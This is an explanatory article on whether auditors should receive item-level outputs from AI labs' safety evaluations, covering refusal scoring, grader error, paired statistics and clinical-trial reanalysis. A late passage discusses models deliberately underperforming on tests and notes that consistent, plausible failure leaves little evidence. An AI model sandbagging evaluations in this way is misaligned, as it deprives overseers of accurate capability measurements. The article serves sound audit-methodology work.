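# Should third parties get item-level outputs to audit the safety evaluation claims of AI labs?

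## What item-level outputs are, and who wants to see them

AI companies test their models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for harmful behaviour, such as deceiving a user. They publish the results in documents usually called system cards or model cards. A system card usually gives a score for each test and a conclusion about risk. It rarely includes the questions, the model's answers or the mark each answer received.

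An item is one question, task or scenario in a safety evaluation. An item-level output is the record for one item, including the prompt, the model's full response, the settings and the score. An aggregate score summarises many items in one number, such as a percentage correct. The grader is the person, program or other AI model that scores a response. Third parties are people and bodies outside the company that made the model. Companies, auditors and researchers disagree about which third parties, if any, should receive item-level outputs, and on what conditions. Medicine has had a similar long dispute over whether drug companies should hand over the records of individual patients in their trials.

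### From a test question to a safety claim

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the threshold for CB-1, the lower of two levels of chemical and biological danger. A model at CB-1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could stand in for the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop a new weapon.

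The first step is choosing the items. They include two long virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, and in which the model must plan how to acquire a pathogen, from start to finish. Anthropic discloses the tasks' subject and developers but understandably keeps the prompts secret, and it refers readers to its earlier cards for a fuller description.

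The version of the model that answers can affect the score, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can do badly on such a test simply by refusing. For several scores, Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the usual safeguards, but it does not specify which scores in the passage that reports them. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Readers cannot tell whether any of those refusals occurred in the two virology tasks, or how the grader counted them.

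The card does not explain how the virology tasks were graded. For a related test, in which the model designs DNA fragments meant to evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, Anthropic concedes that the automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not yield a working virus. Readers therefore know that this grader can make mistakes, but not how often or on which designs.

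Labs may exclude some runs before averaging the scores. Anthropic mentions no exclusions for the virology tasks. Its figure for a separate RNA design test omits the points for runs that fell below the median human score, and the caption does not make clear whether the plotted averages include those runs.

Averaging can hide a good deal. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test with images, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, and it may well be right. A list of the questions on which each model's answer or mark changed would let others check.

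The last two steps, the scores and the conclusion, are public. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology tasks, against a threshold of 0.80, and Anthropic based its conclusion on these and other results, though its wording varies slightly. In the body of the card, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, while in the executive summary it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities".

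A reader of the card thus sees the average, the threshold and the conclusion, but only partial descriptions of the items, answers, gradings and exclusions behind them. Better reporting could fill some of these gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, including the number of items, an account of the grader, the number of runs, and whether the company set its thresholds before or after the test. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a reference to an earlier card earns no credit. But the criteria require just one example item per test, so a report could meet all of them and still leave out nearly every answer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for documenting tests, adds questions about whether the developer tested earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and whether the published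 results came from a version other than the released one.

The CB-1 finding is cautious, and a grading error of a few hundredths would have changed little, because Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having this ability and kept commensurate safeguards in place. Its finding that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2 matters more. The automated tests could not support that finding, since the model scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants at modelling and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic relied instead on sessions in which specialists worked with the model and found it short of original ideas and poor at strategic judgement. The card contains the specialists' ratings and a paraphrase of their complaints, but not the conversations, which might help an outsider judge whether the model lacked the ideas or the specialists failed to draw them out. The second possibility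 is plausible, since Anthropic describes getting the most out of a model as error-prone even for experienced researchers.

### What one record holds

A useful record of a question-and-answer test holds more than the question and the answer. The data format in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) has separate fields for the original item, the adapted prompt that the model received, the model's settings, its response, and one or more scores with the scoring method. Recording both the original item and the adapted prompt matters because a lab may alter a published test. For example, McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI once turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. A score on the altered test means something different from a score on the original, even though the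 two tests have nearly the same name.

The record should also identify the model that answered each prompt, because it may not be the model being tested. When outside evaluators tested Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, a safety filter caught some of their prompts. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's apps passed those prompts to Claude Opus 4.8. The coding tool Claude Code logged the switch separately from the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they were scoring. Evaluators who used the programming interface got a refusal instead and had to decide whether to retry with the other model or record a failure, so two careful evaluators could run the same test and publish different scores.

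A long agent task, in which the model works through many steps with software tools, produces a much bigger record. The main part is the transcript, which contains every message, every tool call and its result, and, where the company shows it, the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers). For example, ExploitBench, one of the hacking tests in Anthropic's card, gives the model a vulnerable build of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and up to 300 turns to build a working attack. Checking programs then award up to 16 "flags" for the stages the model has reached. In one variant of the test, the surrounding software prompts the model to keep trying whenever it stops early. A complete record would show each of those prompts, because the number the model received before succeeding affects what the result means.

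Mythos 5.1 captured 11.80 flags on average in the variant without such prompts. With 41 vulnerabilities and five attempts at each, that average summarizes 205 transcripts of up to 300 turns each. Nobody will read all of them line by line, so access to agent transcripts is of little use without a way to search them.

### Levels of disclosure

A company can disclose its results in more or less detail. From least to most, the levels are these:

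1. An aggregate score, such as 0.81 on a virology task. Companies sometimes begin with less. In a safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, and refers readers to the full system card for more.
2. A breakdown by category. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a reader learns that the model gave harmless responses slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. That locates the problem without showing it.
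3. A sample of outputs. McCaslin and colleagues ask for an item with an answer, blacked out where necessary, and for a statement of whether it is typical of the test.
4. All outputs, in a controlled setting. The outsider may read every record, but only on the company's premises or through a secure system, and under terms that restrict what they may copy or repeat.
5. Public release, after which anyone can download the records. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* comes with an archive on this model, OpenEval, which holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. It draws on widely used benchmarks, so it shows that release on a large scale is practical for ordinary tests, and tells us much less about tests of weapons knowledge.

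Moving from a sample to the full set makes the biggest difference, because the company no longer chooses what the outsider reads. A small public sample may well be less useful to an auditor than a complete set under restricted access. The auditor then also has to check that the set is complete, since an outsider who receives a folder of transcripts can't immediately tell whether others exist.

### Reading the company's outputs, or running another test

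An outsider who doubts a company's safety claim can study the records of the company's test or run a new one. People often call both "independent evaluation", although they show different things. The records show whether the company's evidence supports its claim. A new test shows how the model behaves when someone else chooses the questions, but it won't reveal that the company's grader passed wrong answers or that someone dropped the worst runs. Studying the records, in turn, won't reveal a danger the company never tested for.

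In an example from the same card, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also had ten business days of access to the model, with visible reasoning, and ran three tests of its own choosing. It therefore had item-level outputs from its own tests, but its account of what Anthropic supplied lists scores, not the outputs behind them. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

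Replication, in which the outsider repeats the company's test and compares results, lies between the two. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats replication as one way to confirm a company's findings but notes its difficulties. The outsider needs a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and even then the model may answer differently the second time. The Forum's other methods are reviews of a test's design and of the reasoning from results to conclusion, and it accepts that a design review cannot catch errors that arise only when the test runs. Many such errors would leave traces in the saved outputs. Reading those outputs is cheaper than replication and gives more direct evidence of what happened in the test than a design review does.

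### Who would receive them

An argument for giving records to one kind of third party may fail for another. The third parties usually considered are evaluators under contract to the company, government institutes, regulators, independent researchers and the general public.

The risk that transcripts could teach someone to make a weapon is a strong reason not to publish them, but a weak reason to withhold them from a government institute whose staff already handle such material. Contamination, the leak of test items or answers into a model's training data, is also mainly a risk of publication. A regulator who keeps the files on a secure server adds little to that risk.

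A contracted evaluator may see a great deal but be free to report little of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. An independent researcher has no client to please, but the company has less control over what they do with dangerous or confidential material. Of these parties, only a regulator could punish a false claim, which is a reason to give it the records even if researchers would read them more skilfully. Only public release would let users check how a model handles cases like their own.

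Companies already sort recipients this way. In a post about the hacking abilities of its Astra model, OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations". It also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for the riskier work.

### The comparison with clinical trials

Evidence from a drug trial exists in three main forms. The most detailed is individual participant data, which records each patient's treatment, measurements and side effects. The drug company uses these records to compile a clinical study report, a technical document for regulators that often runs to thousands of pages and includes the trial's plan and full tables of results. Most doctors see only the published paper, which is perhaps ten pages long.

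An item-level output corresponds to a patient's record, and a system card to the published paper. The middle term is harder to match, but an unredacted internal risk report probably comes nearest. Anthropic publishes a version of its report with many of the indicators of research speed blacked out. The most important similarity here is that in both fields a company with a commercial interest chooses what to measure, decides which cases to exclude, takes averages and writes the account that outsiders read. McCaslin and colleagues took trial reporting as one of their precedents, citing CONSORT, the guideline for what a paper on a trial must include.

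The analogy with patient records is looser in other respects. Researchers cannot repeat a drug trial on the same patients as if they had never taken the drug, but they can quickly rerun a test on a model. An outsider with access to the model can therefore produce new evidence instead of asking for the old, so some of the case for sharing patient records does not apply to item-level outputs. How much of it still applies depends on how practical retesting is. Outsiders can rarely use the helpful-only snapshots behind some of the most important scores, and models are soon replaced. For example, Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced its successor on 9 November.

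Privacy is also less of a concern, since most test prompts aren't about real people. But OpenAI drew some of its harder safety prompts from real use of its products, and one of Anthropic's tests gives the model a snapshot of the company's internal messages.

Disclosure is harder for AI evaluations than for medical research for two reasons. A good answer to a virology task might help someone cause harm, which a patient's blood-pressure readings would not. A test item can also become worthless once future models have trained on it, whereas a patient's record stays just as useful after other researchers read it.

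### The main positions

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for releasing item-level data publicly by default, wherever law and ethics permit. It allows for limiting access to verified users, keeping some items secret, and delaying release.

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information. They argue that publication alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would read the full audit report, and everyone else would read a summary or a redacted version.

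McCaslin and colleagues focus on fuller public reporting. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company would show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would add a statement to the model report.

The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts". It says assessors should receive documentation, test results and sometimes controlled use of the model, but "only the minimum information necessary".

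Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports objections. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, expects that such evaluators would absorb the company's culture and that politics and commerce would determine the redactions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, doubts that auditors should mainly ask for records. He thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors most need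 to talk to the people who built the system.

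## What individual outputs reveal that a summary score hides

Chiodo is doubtful about auditors who mainly ask for records. Such records would be useful largely because very different sets of answers can produce the same published percentage, and some of the differences are large enough to move a model across a danger threshold.

### Refusals

Suppose a company asks a model 200 questions about dangerous biology, having decided beforehand that a score of 35% would call for stronger safeguards. The model gets 60 right, so the company reports a score of 30%, which is below the threshold. But if the model refused 50 of the questions, it attempted only 150, and its score on those was 40%, which is above the threshold.

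Both figures are correct. The 30% measures how much the model disclosed, and the 40% estimates how much it knows, assuming it would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Without that assumption, it could have got anywhere from none to all of those 50 questions right, so its score with no refusals would lie between 60/200 and 110/200, or 30% and 55%. The width of that range always equals the share of questions the model refused, here 25 points. Reaching 35% takes 70 correct answers, so the verdict depends on whether the model could have answered at least 10 of the 50 correctly, a success rate of 20%, which is half its rate on the questions it attempted. It probably could have done so, unless it mostly refused the hard questions.

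*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals as wrong so that every model is scored on the same number of questions and can't raise its score by skipping difficult ones. This is the cautious choice for a licensing exam, where the main worry is passing someone who ought to fail. In a test for dangerous knowledge, the main worry is missing knowledge the model has, and counting refusals as wrong makes the model look safer. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore reports a model's knowledge, its refusals and the harmfulness of its answers separately. A model that refuses nearly everything may still give useful help on the few questions it answers.

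Refusal rates in real tests can be far higher than 25%. In April 2026, SecureBio had a week of access to pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared one of them with earlier models. On its test about especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 more than 90%. Depending on how Opus 4 would have answered the questions it refused, its score on the full test could fall anywhere in a range more than 90 points wide. Its high score on the few questions it did answer is poor evidence about the rest.

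Even when models refuse only a minority of questions, the way those refusals are scored can change how the models rank. On a test of very rare expert knowledge, the GPT-5.5 version scored 53.2%, behind GPT-5.2 at 56.2% and GPT-5.4 at 57.2%, when SecureBio left the older models' refusals out of the calculation. Each of the older models had refused about 16% of the questions, while the GPT-5.5 version refused only 4.9%. If the older models' refusals count as wrong, their scores drop to roughly 47% and 48%, below that of the GPT-5.5 version.

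A company could address much of this without releasing any answers. If it published the number of refusals, anyone could work out the 30%, 40% and 55% figures. But the count doesn't identify which questions the model refused. With item-level records, an auditor could check how another model, or a version without safeguards, did on those 50 questions and narrow the range.

The count also depends on what evaluators classify as a refusal. In SecureBio's tests of protein design with biological AI tools, the model often wrote that it could not help and then carried on, sometimes far enough to complete the task. On one of the nine tasks, every run contained a refusal, yet the average score was above zero. SecureBio's refusal-corrected figures exclude every run that contains a refusal, even those in which the model went on to earn marks. That is a reasonable way to estimate ability, but an assessment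 of danger should keep the runs in which a "refusal" contains a working answer, and only someone who reads the outputs will find them.

### Grading errors

AI models often grade the answers of other models, because they are much cheaper than people. Such a grader can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. If both are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening recovers the true rate from the reported one:

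true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 20 of 1,000 answers as harmful, and the company reports a harmful rate of 2%. If the grader catches only 40% of harmful answers and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.02/0.4, or 5%. The grader missed 30 of the 50 harmful answers.

The assumption of no false alarms matters a great deal. If the grader wrongly flags just 1% of harmless answers, the same formula gives a true rate of 0.01/0.39, or about 2.6%. If it wrongly flags 2%, the true rate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 20 flags. A reported rate of 2% could therefore mean a true rate anywhere from zero to 5%. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test of how well AI graders judge conversations between people and AI companions, graders flagged from 3% to 90% of the harmless conversations, depending on the grader.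 Those conversations are unusually hard to judge, but graders with no false alarms still seem rare.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI graders and shows that the raw figure can err in either direction. When harmful answers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than missed harmful answers, which makes the raw figure too high. When harmful answers are common, the misses outnumber the false alarms and the figure is too low.

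Microsoft researchers Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) measured both kinds of error, missed harm and false alarms, against human judgement in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*. Trained annotators checked 1,250 model responses for four kinds of harm, making 5,000 decisions in all, and found harm in 146 of them (2.9%). A grader built on GPT-5 caught 70 of the 146, missed 76 and raised 233 false alarms. It would therefore have reported harm in 303 of the 5,000 decisions (6.1%), about twice the annotators' rate.

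Another grader, built on DeepSeek V3.1, had a total close to the true one despite making many errors. Its precision and recall imply that it caught only 47 of the 146 harmful items and raised 74 false alarms. It therefore flagged 121 items, or 2.4%, compared with the true 2.9%. Anyone who checked only the totals would prefer this grader, although it missed two-thirds of the harmful items and most of what it flagged was harmless. Its errors nearly cancelled out, but they might well not on the next model, and nobody could tell that from the total.

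The annotated responses also showed what kinds of mistakes the GPT-5 grader made. In 63 of its 76 misses, the harmful content had an educational, medical, historical, fictional or similar framing. Of its 233 false alarms, 143 were safe text that merely mentioned something alarming, for example by referring to crisis support. A model that tends to present harmful content as history would presumably score well with this grader. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover all levels of severity, so none of these rates describes ordinary use.

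Correcting for grader error is harder than it looks from the formula. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.4 in the first calculation above, so every point of error in the observed rate becomes 2.5 points in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports much smaller divisors that changed with the model under test. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the divisor was 0.38 for answers from one small model and 0.09 for answers from another. Reusing one model's error rates to correct another's score can therefore make the result worse. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected estimate put the weaker model ahead with high confidence.

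An auditor needs a sample of human-graded outputs from the model being evaluated. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with a fairly good grader, about 200 human-labelled answers can bring the uncertainty interval below ten percentage points. But a ten-point interval is too wide to distinguish a harmful-answer rate of 2% from one of 5%. If the true rate is 5%, a random sample of 200 answers would include only about ten harmful ones from which to estimate how many the grader misses. Measuring rare harms therefore requires more labels or a better way of choosing which answers to label.

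A company could label a sample of outputs itself and publish its grader's error rates, which would be better than publishing only a percentage. But outsiders would still have to trust the company's labels, and the disagreement is often about what counts as harmful. If they have the outputs, they can grade them again. For example, one record in OpenEval, the public archive of item-level results, contains an answer by Gemini 3 Pro Preview that GPT-4o scored at 0.78. It also includes the checklist GPT-4o used, so anyone who doubts the score can apply the checklist to the answer.

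### Comparing two models

Labs often make comparative safety claims, such as that a new model is safer than the last one or no more capable of something dangerous. Suppose two models take the same 1,000-item safety test, and one handles 80% of the items properly and the other 83%. The difference might be real, or the questions chosen for the test might happen to favor the second model.

A reader who has only the two scores must treat them as separate samples. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary by chance, is √(0.80 × 0.20/1,000), or 1.26 points, for the first model and √(0.83 × 0.17/1,000), or 1.19 points, for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(1.26² + 1.19²), or 1.74 points. Dividing the three-point difference by 1.74 gives a z-score of about 1.7, just short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require for statistical significance.

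With the item-level scores, the reader can compare the models question by question. Items that both models pass or both fail don't show which is better. Suppose that only the second model passes 50 of the items and only the first passes another 20. If the models were equally good, those 70 items would split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √70, or about 8.4. The actual difference is 30, or about 3.6 standard deviations, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

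The same two scores are compatible with several other splits:

| Items only the first model passes | Items only the second model passes | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 70 | 100 | 2.3 |
| 170 | 200 | 1.6 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide written at Anthropic, recommends the paired comparison wherever it is practical. It also notes that a company can publish one extra number, the correlation between the two models' scores, which readers can use to calculate the paired standard error. In the case of 50 and 20, the correlation would be about 0.77. This option weakens the argument for releasing item-level scores. But calculating the correlation requires both sets of scores, so it doesn't help compare models from two companies that keep their records private.

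The correlation also doesn't identify the 20 items that the older model passed and the newer one failed. Although a three-point improvement is good on average, a regulator might still want to know whether those 20 items have something in common, such as a language or a type of weapon.

Item-level data can also show that a result is less certain than it seemed. The calculations so far assume that each item is a separate piece of evidence, and in many tests it is not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled on a mathematics test that repeats the same problems in several languages, and rose by only a tenth on a third test, which has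 a little over three questions per passage.

Safety tests often contain many versions of one scenario, so this could easily affect a safety claim. Suppose the 1,000 items were really 100 scenarios, each worded ten ways, and each model either passed or failed all ten wordings of a scenario. The 50 and 20 items would then represent only five and two scenarios. The z-score would fall from 3.6 to about 1.1, leaving little evidence that the second model is safer. To discover this, an auditor needs to know which items belong together, so a list of marks without item text or group labels would not be enough.

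The margin of error from repeated runs can also understate the uncertainty in a score. SecureBio reports that the GPT-5.5 version scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on its 322-question virology test, based on at least ten runs. That margin seems to cover only the variation between runs on the same questions. If the average scores on individual questions were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the choice of questions alone would add a standard error of about 1.6 points. Someone with the average score on each question could calculate this error without assuming how the scores are spread.

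Miller estimates that a test needs about 1,000 independent questions for a good chance of detecting a three-point difference between models. On the same assumptions, a test with 322 questions would reliably detect differences of about five points or more. Having the records doesn't make the test much more sensitive, but it does let an auditor work out the smallest difference the company's test could have detected, and so whether "no significant increase in risk" is a finding or just the result of a small test.

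### How many transcripts to read

The calculations so far depend more on scores and labels than on reading transcripts. Other faults, such as a broken tool or a model that found the answer key, appear only in the transcripts, which are long. If a fault affects a share p of all transcripts, an auditor who reads n of them at random will miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the auditor needs to read 59 transcripts if it affects 5% of transcripts (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05) and 299 if it affects 1%.

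A company might put perhaps five transcripts in an appendix. If it picked them at random, a reader would have a 23% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 5% of outputs. With a single random transcript, the chance would be 5%. These figures don't apply if the company picked the transcripts for clarity or because they looked good.

Reading 59 transcripts is manageable. Anthropic's V8 hacking test, for instance, produced 205 for one model in one variant. But if a reader doesn't find the fault in a random sample of 59, they can conclude only that it probably affects fewer than 5% of the transcripts. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises the fault on sight. A reader who notices it half the time needs about 120 transcripts. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs could matter a lot in a model with millions of users, and a random sample would need about 30,000 transcripts to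 be likely to include it.

To find rare faults, an auditor needs a way to choose which items to read. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that flags questions whose pattern of right and wrong answers doesn't fit the rest of the test, so that experts can review them. Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions proved to be faulty, though this figure doesn't show how many faulty questions the method missed. The statistical step uses only the marks, so an auditor could start with a table that contains nothing dangerous and then ask for the text of particular items.

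### What Jiang and colleagues found in OpenEval

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, the position paper by Hang Jiang, Susu Zhang and colleagues that accompanies OpenEval, also bases its argument on patterns in the marks. It starts from the gap between a score and what people take it to mean. A score on a reasoning test is useful only if reasoning is what raises it, and a single average can't settle that. The individual responses could, but evaluators routinely discard them once they have the average. Professional standards in educational testing have long asked test-makers who report a single score for evidence that the items are related in a way that justifies one.

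Jiang and colleagues calculated two figures for each question in MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. The difficulty index is the share of models that answered correctly. Discrimination is the correlation between success on that question and the score on the rest of the test. A good question has high discrimination because stronger models do better on it, and one MMLU question reached 0.84. Other questions were near zero or negative, which means that models with good overall scores did no better on them than weak models, or did worse. Such questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

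These cases were part of a wider pattern. On 144 of the 567 questions in the MMLU sample, fewer than a fifth of the models were right. The average discrimination of those 144 was slightly below zero, so as a group, the hardest quarter of the sample did almost nothing to separate good models from bad ones. MMLU-Pro had higher discrimination in all five difficulty bands, though in two of them the difference could have been chance. But more than a third of its 1,000 questions were too easy for recent models, with over 80% of the models answering each one correctly.

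Jiang and colleagues' most striking result comes from a much simpler test, a part of the old bAbI set of reasoning exercises that asks the model to deduce which animal someone is afraid of. They grouped the questions according to which models got them right. The groups followed the answers, though they should have reflected the difficulty of the deductions if the test measured deduction. All 240 questions whose answer was "sheep" fell into one group, nearly all the "wolf" questions into another, and the "mouse" and "cat" questions into a third. The models evidently differed partly in their tendency to name particular animals, perhaps because fear of wolves is common sense. The percentage correct would not show any of this.

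Item-level data can also support a test's design. In the same kind of analysis, differences between models on MMLU-Pro were more closely related to the type of thinking a question required, such as multi-step calculation or recall, than to its subject. This is roughly what the test's designers had intended. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to help name these types and treat the labels as exploratory.

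It is less clear how much of this applies to auditing a safety claim. The analyses of MMLU and MMLU-Pro used 66 and 72 models. A company may have run its confidential virology test on only five or six, and a correlation across six models is mostly noise. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that many models also share training data and ancestors, so even 72 of them provide less independent evidence than 72 unrelated models would. An auditor of a single company would probably learn more from checking refusals and regrading a sample of answers than from psychometric analysis. The psychometric case for sharing item-level outputs is strongest for public benchmarks, or for a government institute that collects results on the same test from several companies.

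Jiang and colleagues argue that releasing the responses requires no new testing, because the responses already exist, and that the remaining work is mostly converting and checking files. They concede that a shared archive needs ongoing funding and staff.

### What the outputs cannot show

An auditor can study only the tests that the company hands over. Suppose a model would correctly answer 38% of all possible questions of some kind, and the threshold is 35%. On one test of 200 questions, it has about a one in six chance of falling below the threshold by luck. If the company runs five such tests, each with its own questions, the chance that at least one falls below is about 60%. If the company then reports only a test that fell below, it can give an auditor every transcript, all accurate and properly graded, and the auditor will find nothing wrong. The remedy is a list of every test the company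 ran, ideally one it drew up before it saw the results.

Complete and accurate records can still come from a test that measures the wrong thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a coding benchmark with very stable scores whose questions came from a popular tutorial website. The models that did best had trained on that website, but someone who read their excellent answers without access to the training data would have little reason to suspect memorisation. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* raises a related doubt about tests for biological weapons. Around half of OpenAI's biological risk tests, and some 80% of Google DeepMind's, were question-and-answer benchmarks that a program could mark. Models soon reach the top of such tests, and it is uncertain how much that implies about building a weapon. Rereading the answers to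 these easy tests would not help much, and Epoch AI thinks firmer conclusions may require harder ones.

Reading individual outputs can turn up signs of weak elicitation, meaning that the test failed to draw out what the model can do. When SecureBio's staff read the GPT-5.5 transcripts, they saw strong biological reasoning alongside simple slips, such as bad indentation in a Python script. A reader could reasonably suspect that a better set-up would have raised the score, but finding out by how much requires running the test again with the model.

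Deliberate underperformance is harder still to detect. A model that can answer a question correctly but deliberately gives a wrong answer may produce the same record as a model that can't answer it. Visible reasoning sometimes reveals the deliberate failure, and so may an odd pattern of scores, such as failure on easy questions and success on hard ones. Researchers have tried to detect such patterns with item response theory, a statistical model of how ability and difficulty affect a score. But a model that fails consistently and plausibly leaves little evidence of either kind.

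All these checks also assume that the records are complete and unaltered. A company that wanted to deceive could delete the worst transcripts or change a few scores, and the edited set might look normal unless the company had kept its logs in a form that exposes later changes. Rerunning some of the items on the same model would catch crude tampering but probably not a few careful edits, since answers vary from run to run.

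## How often reanalysis of trial data changes the findings

A reanalysis tests a reported finding by analyzing the existing data again. For a clinical trial, this usually requires individual participant data, the records behind the published averages. Three medical studies counted how often such checks found something different or wrong. They reported rates of 35%, zero and 44%, all of which depend heavily on how the trials entered the sample.

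### Reanalyses that reached print

In *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014), Ebrahim and colleagues searched a large database of medical papers for every reanalysis that used patients' records to test the same question as the original trial. They found only 37, of which 13 (35%) implied a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat, or how many. Nine of the 13 favoured treating more patients, one favoured treating fewer, and three favoured treating a different group.

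Most reanalysts changed the method. In 18 cases they used a different statistical approach, and in 12 they defined or measured the outcome differently. Some also found mistakes, such as patients the original researchers should have excluded. But the conclusion often changed because the reanalysts made a different reasonable choice about method. Similarly, an AI company's score can cross a danger threshold when someone counts refusals differently.

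At least one of the original trial authors took part in 32 of the 37 reanalyses. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the rate of changed findings. The original authors know the data best, but they have little reason to publish a reanalysis that embarrasses them. The lean towards treating more patients might reflect their belief in their treatment, but thirteen cases are too few to be confident of that.

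Publication bias probably raises the rate. John Ioannidis, the study's senior author, told Conger (2014, *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers*) that the high proportion "may be partly an artifact", because reanalyses that merely confirm the original struggle to get published. The effect could be large. If only 10% of all reanalyses changed a conclusion, but those were five times as likely to be published as the rest, 36% of the published ones would report a change. The 35% is therefore a poor guide to how many trials' conclusions would change if someone reanalysed all of them.

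### Trials whose authors sent the data

One way round this problem is to choose the trials first and then ask for the data. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, did this with 37 trials from *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, two journals that made data sharing a condition of publication. They emailed the trial authors, sent up to three reminders, and obtained usable data for 17 trials (46%). For each of those 17, they repeated the analysis of the primary outcome, the main result the trial was designed to measure.

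Researchers tried to reproduce the results of 17 trials and fully succeeded for 14. In two more, they found small discrepancies, one of them from an error in the statistical code, but reached the same conclusion. They couldn't repeat the analysis of the last trial because its methods weren't described in enough detail.

That is reassuring about those 16 trials but is little evidence about the other 21. As with a model that refuses questions, the missing results leave a range: the share of all 37 trials that would have failed the check could be anywhere from zero to 21/37, or 57%. Naudet and colleagues point out that authors who are confident in their results may be more willing to share their data. Seven teams never answered the request for data, two agreed and then stopped replying, and six refused, though none of those six cited patients' privacy. Another two trials, both by one team, dropped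 out because the team wanted £607 to prepare the files.

*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* later applied the same approach to trials behind European drug applications. The reanalysts obtained data for 10 of 62 trials and reproduced the conclusions of all 10. Their reported success rate of 16% mostly measures access to data, because they counted the 52 missing trials as not reproducible. Across the two studies, reanalysis of 26 trials contradicted no conclusions. Those 26 weren't a random sample, since the authors or sponsors decided whether to share data. If they had been, the true rate of contradiction would probably be below about 11%.

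### Trials submitted to one journal

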